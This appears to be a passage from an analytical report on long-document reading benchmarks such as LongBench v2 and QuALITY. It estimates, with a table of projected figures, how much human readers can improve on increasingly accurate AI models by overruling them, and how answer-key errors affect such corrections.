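Model scores on other long-document tests cannot be compared directly with the 53.7% that human reviewers scored on LongBench v2, because the questions are different. For example, SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 63.0 on the original LongBench, measured before the final stages of the model's training, and 94.6 on RULER, an artificial test of finding and tracking details in long inputs.

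People who read the whole story might still improve on GPT-5-mini, since the majority vote of Pang and colleagues' careful readers was correct on 89.1% of the hard subset. But those readers came from the same pool of workers whose votes helped set the answer key, and paying people to read every story in full would be expensive.

Hurried readers have rapidly less room to correct models as the models improve. On QuALITY, the majority vote was right on 16 of the model's 35 errors, or 46%. The table assumes that this share and the majority vote's overall accuracy of 61.1% stay the same. Only the 80.6% row uses real results.

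| Model's accuracy | Only people right | Only model right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 15.1% | 21.0% | 1 to 1.4 |
| 80.6% | 8.9% | 28.3% | 1 to 3.2 |
| 90% | 4.6% | 33.5% | 1 to 7 |
| 95% | 2.3% | 36.2% | 1 to 16 |
| 98% | 0.9% | 37.8% | 1 to 41 |

In 2022, people using a model outscored it by ten points, and that model's score was close to the 67% row. At that level, people could correct many errors, and when they disagreed with the model, it was only slightly more likely than they were to be right. When the model scores 95%, people would add just over two points even if they always chose correctly between its answer and their own.

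Suppose people overrule the model whenever they feel certain, and they feel certain on half of the questions where only they are right and on a tenth of those where only the model is right. That would be good discrimination. Overruling would raise the score by 1.6 points with a model at 80.6%, but lower it by about one point with a model at 90% and by two and a half with a model at 95%, even though people recognise their correct answers just as well in each case.

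People could avoid the loss by learning how accurate the new model is and overruling it less often. But to improve on the model when it is 95% accurate, they would need to feel some level of certainty more than 16 times as often when only they are right as when only the model is right.

The table may also overstate how much people add, because a better model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Some answers marked wrong will also be right, because the answer key has mistakes. A model with 95% accuracy would be marked wrong on nine of the 180 test questions. If the key is wrong on 3% of the questions and the model answers those correctly, about five of the nine would be mistakes in the key. A person who changed those five answers to match the key would raise the team's score while making its answers worse.
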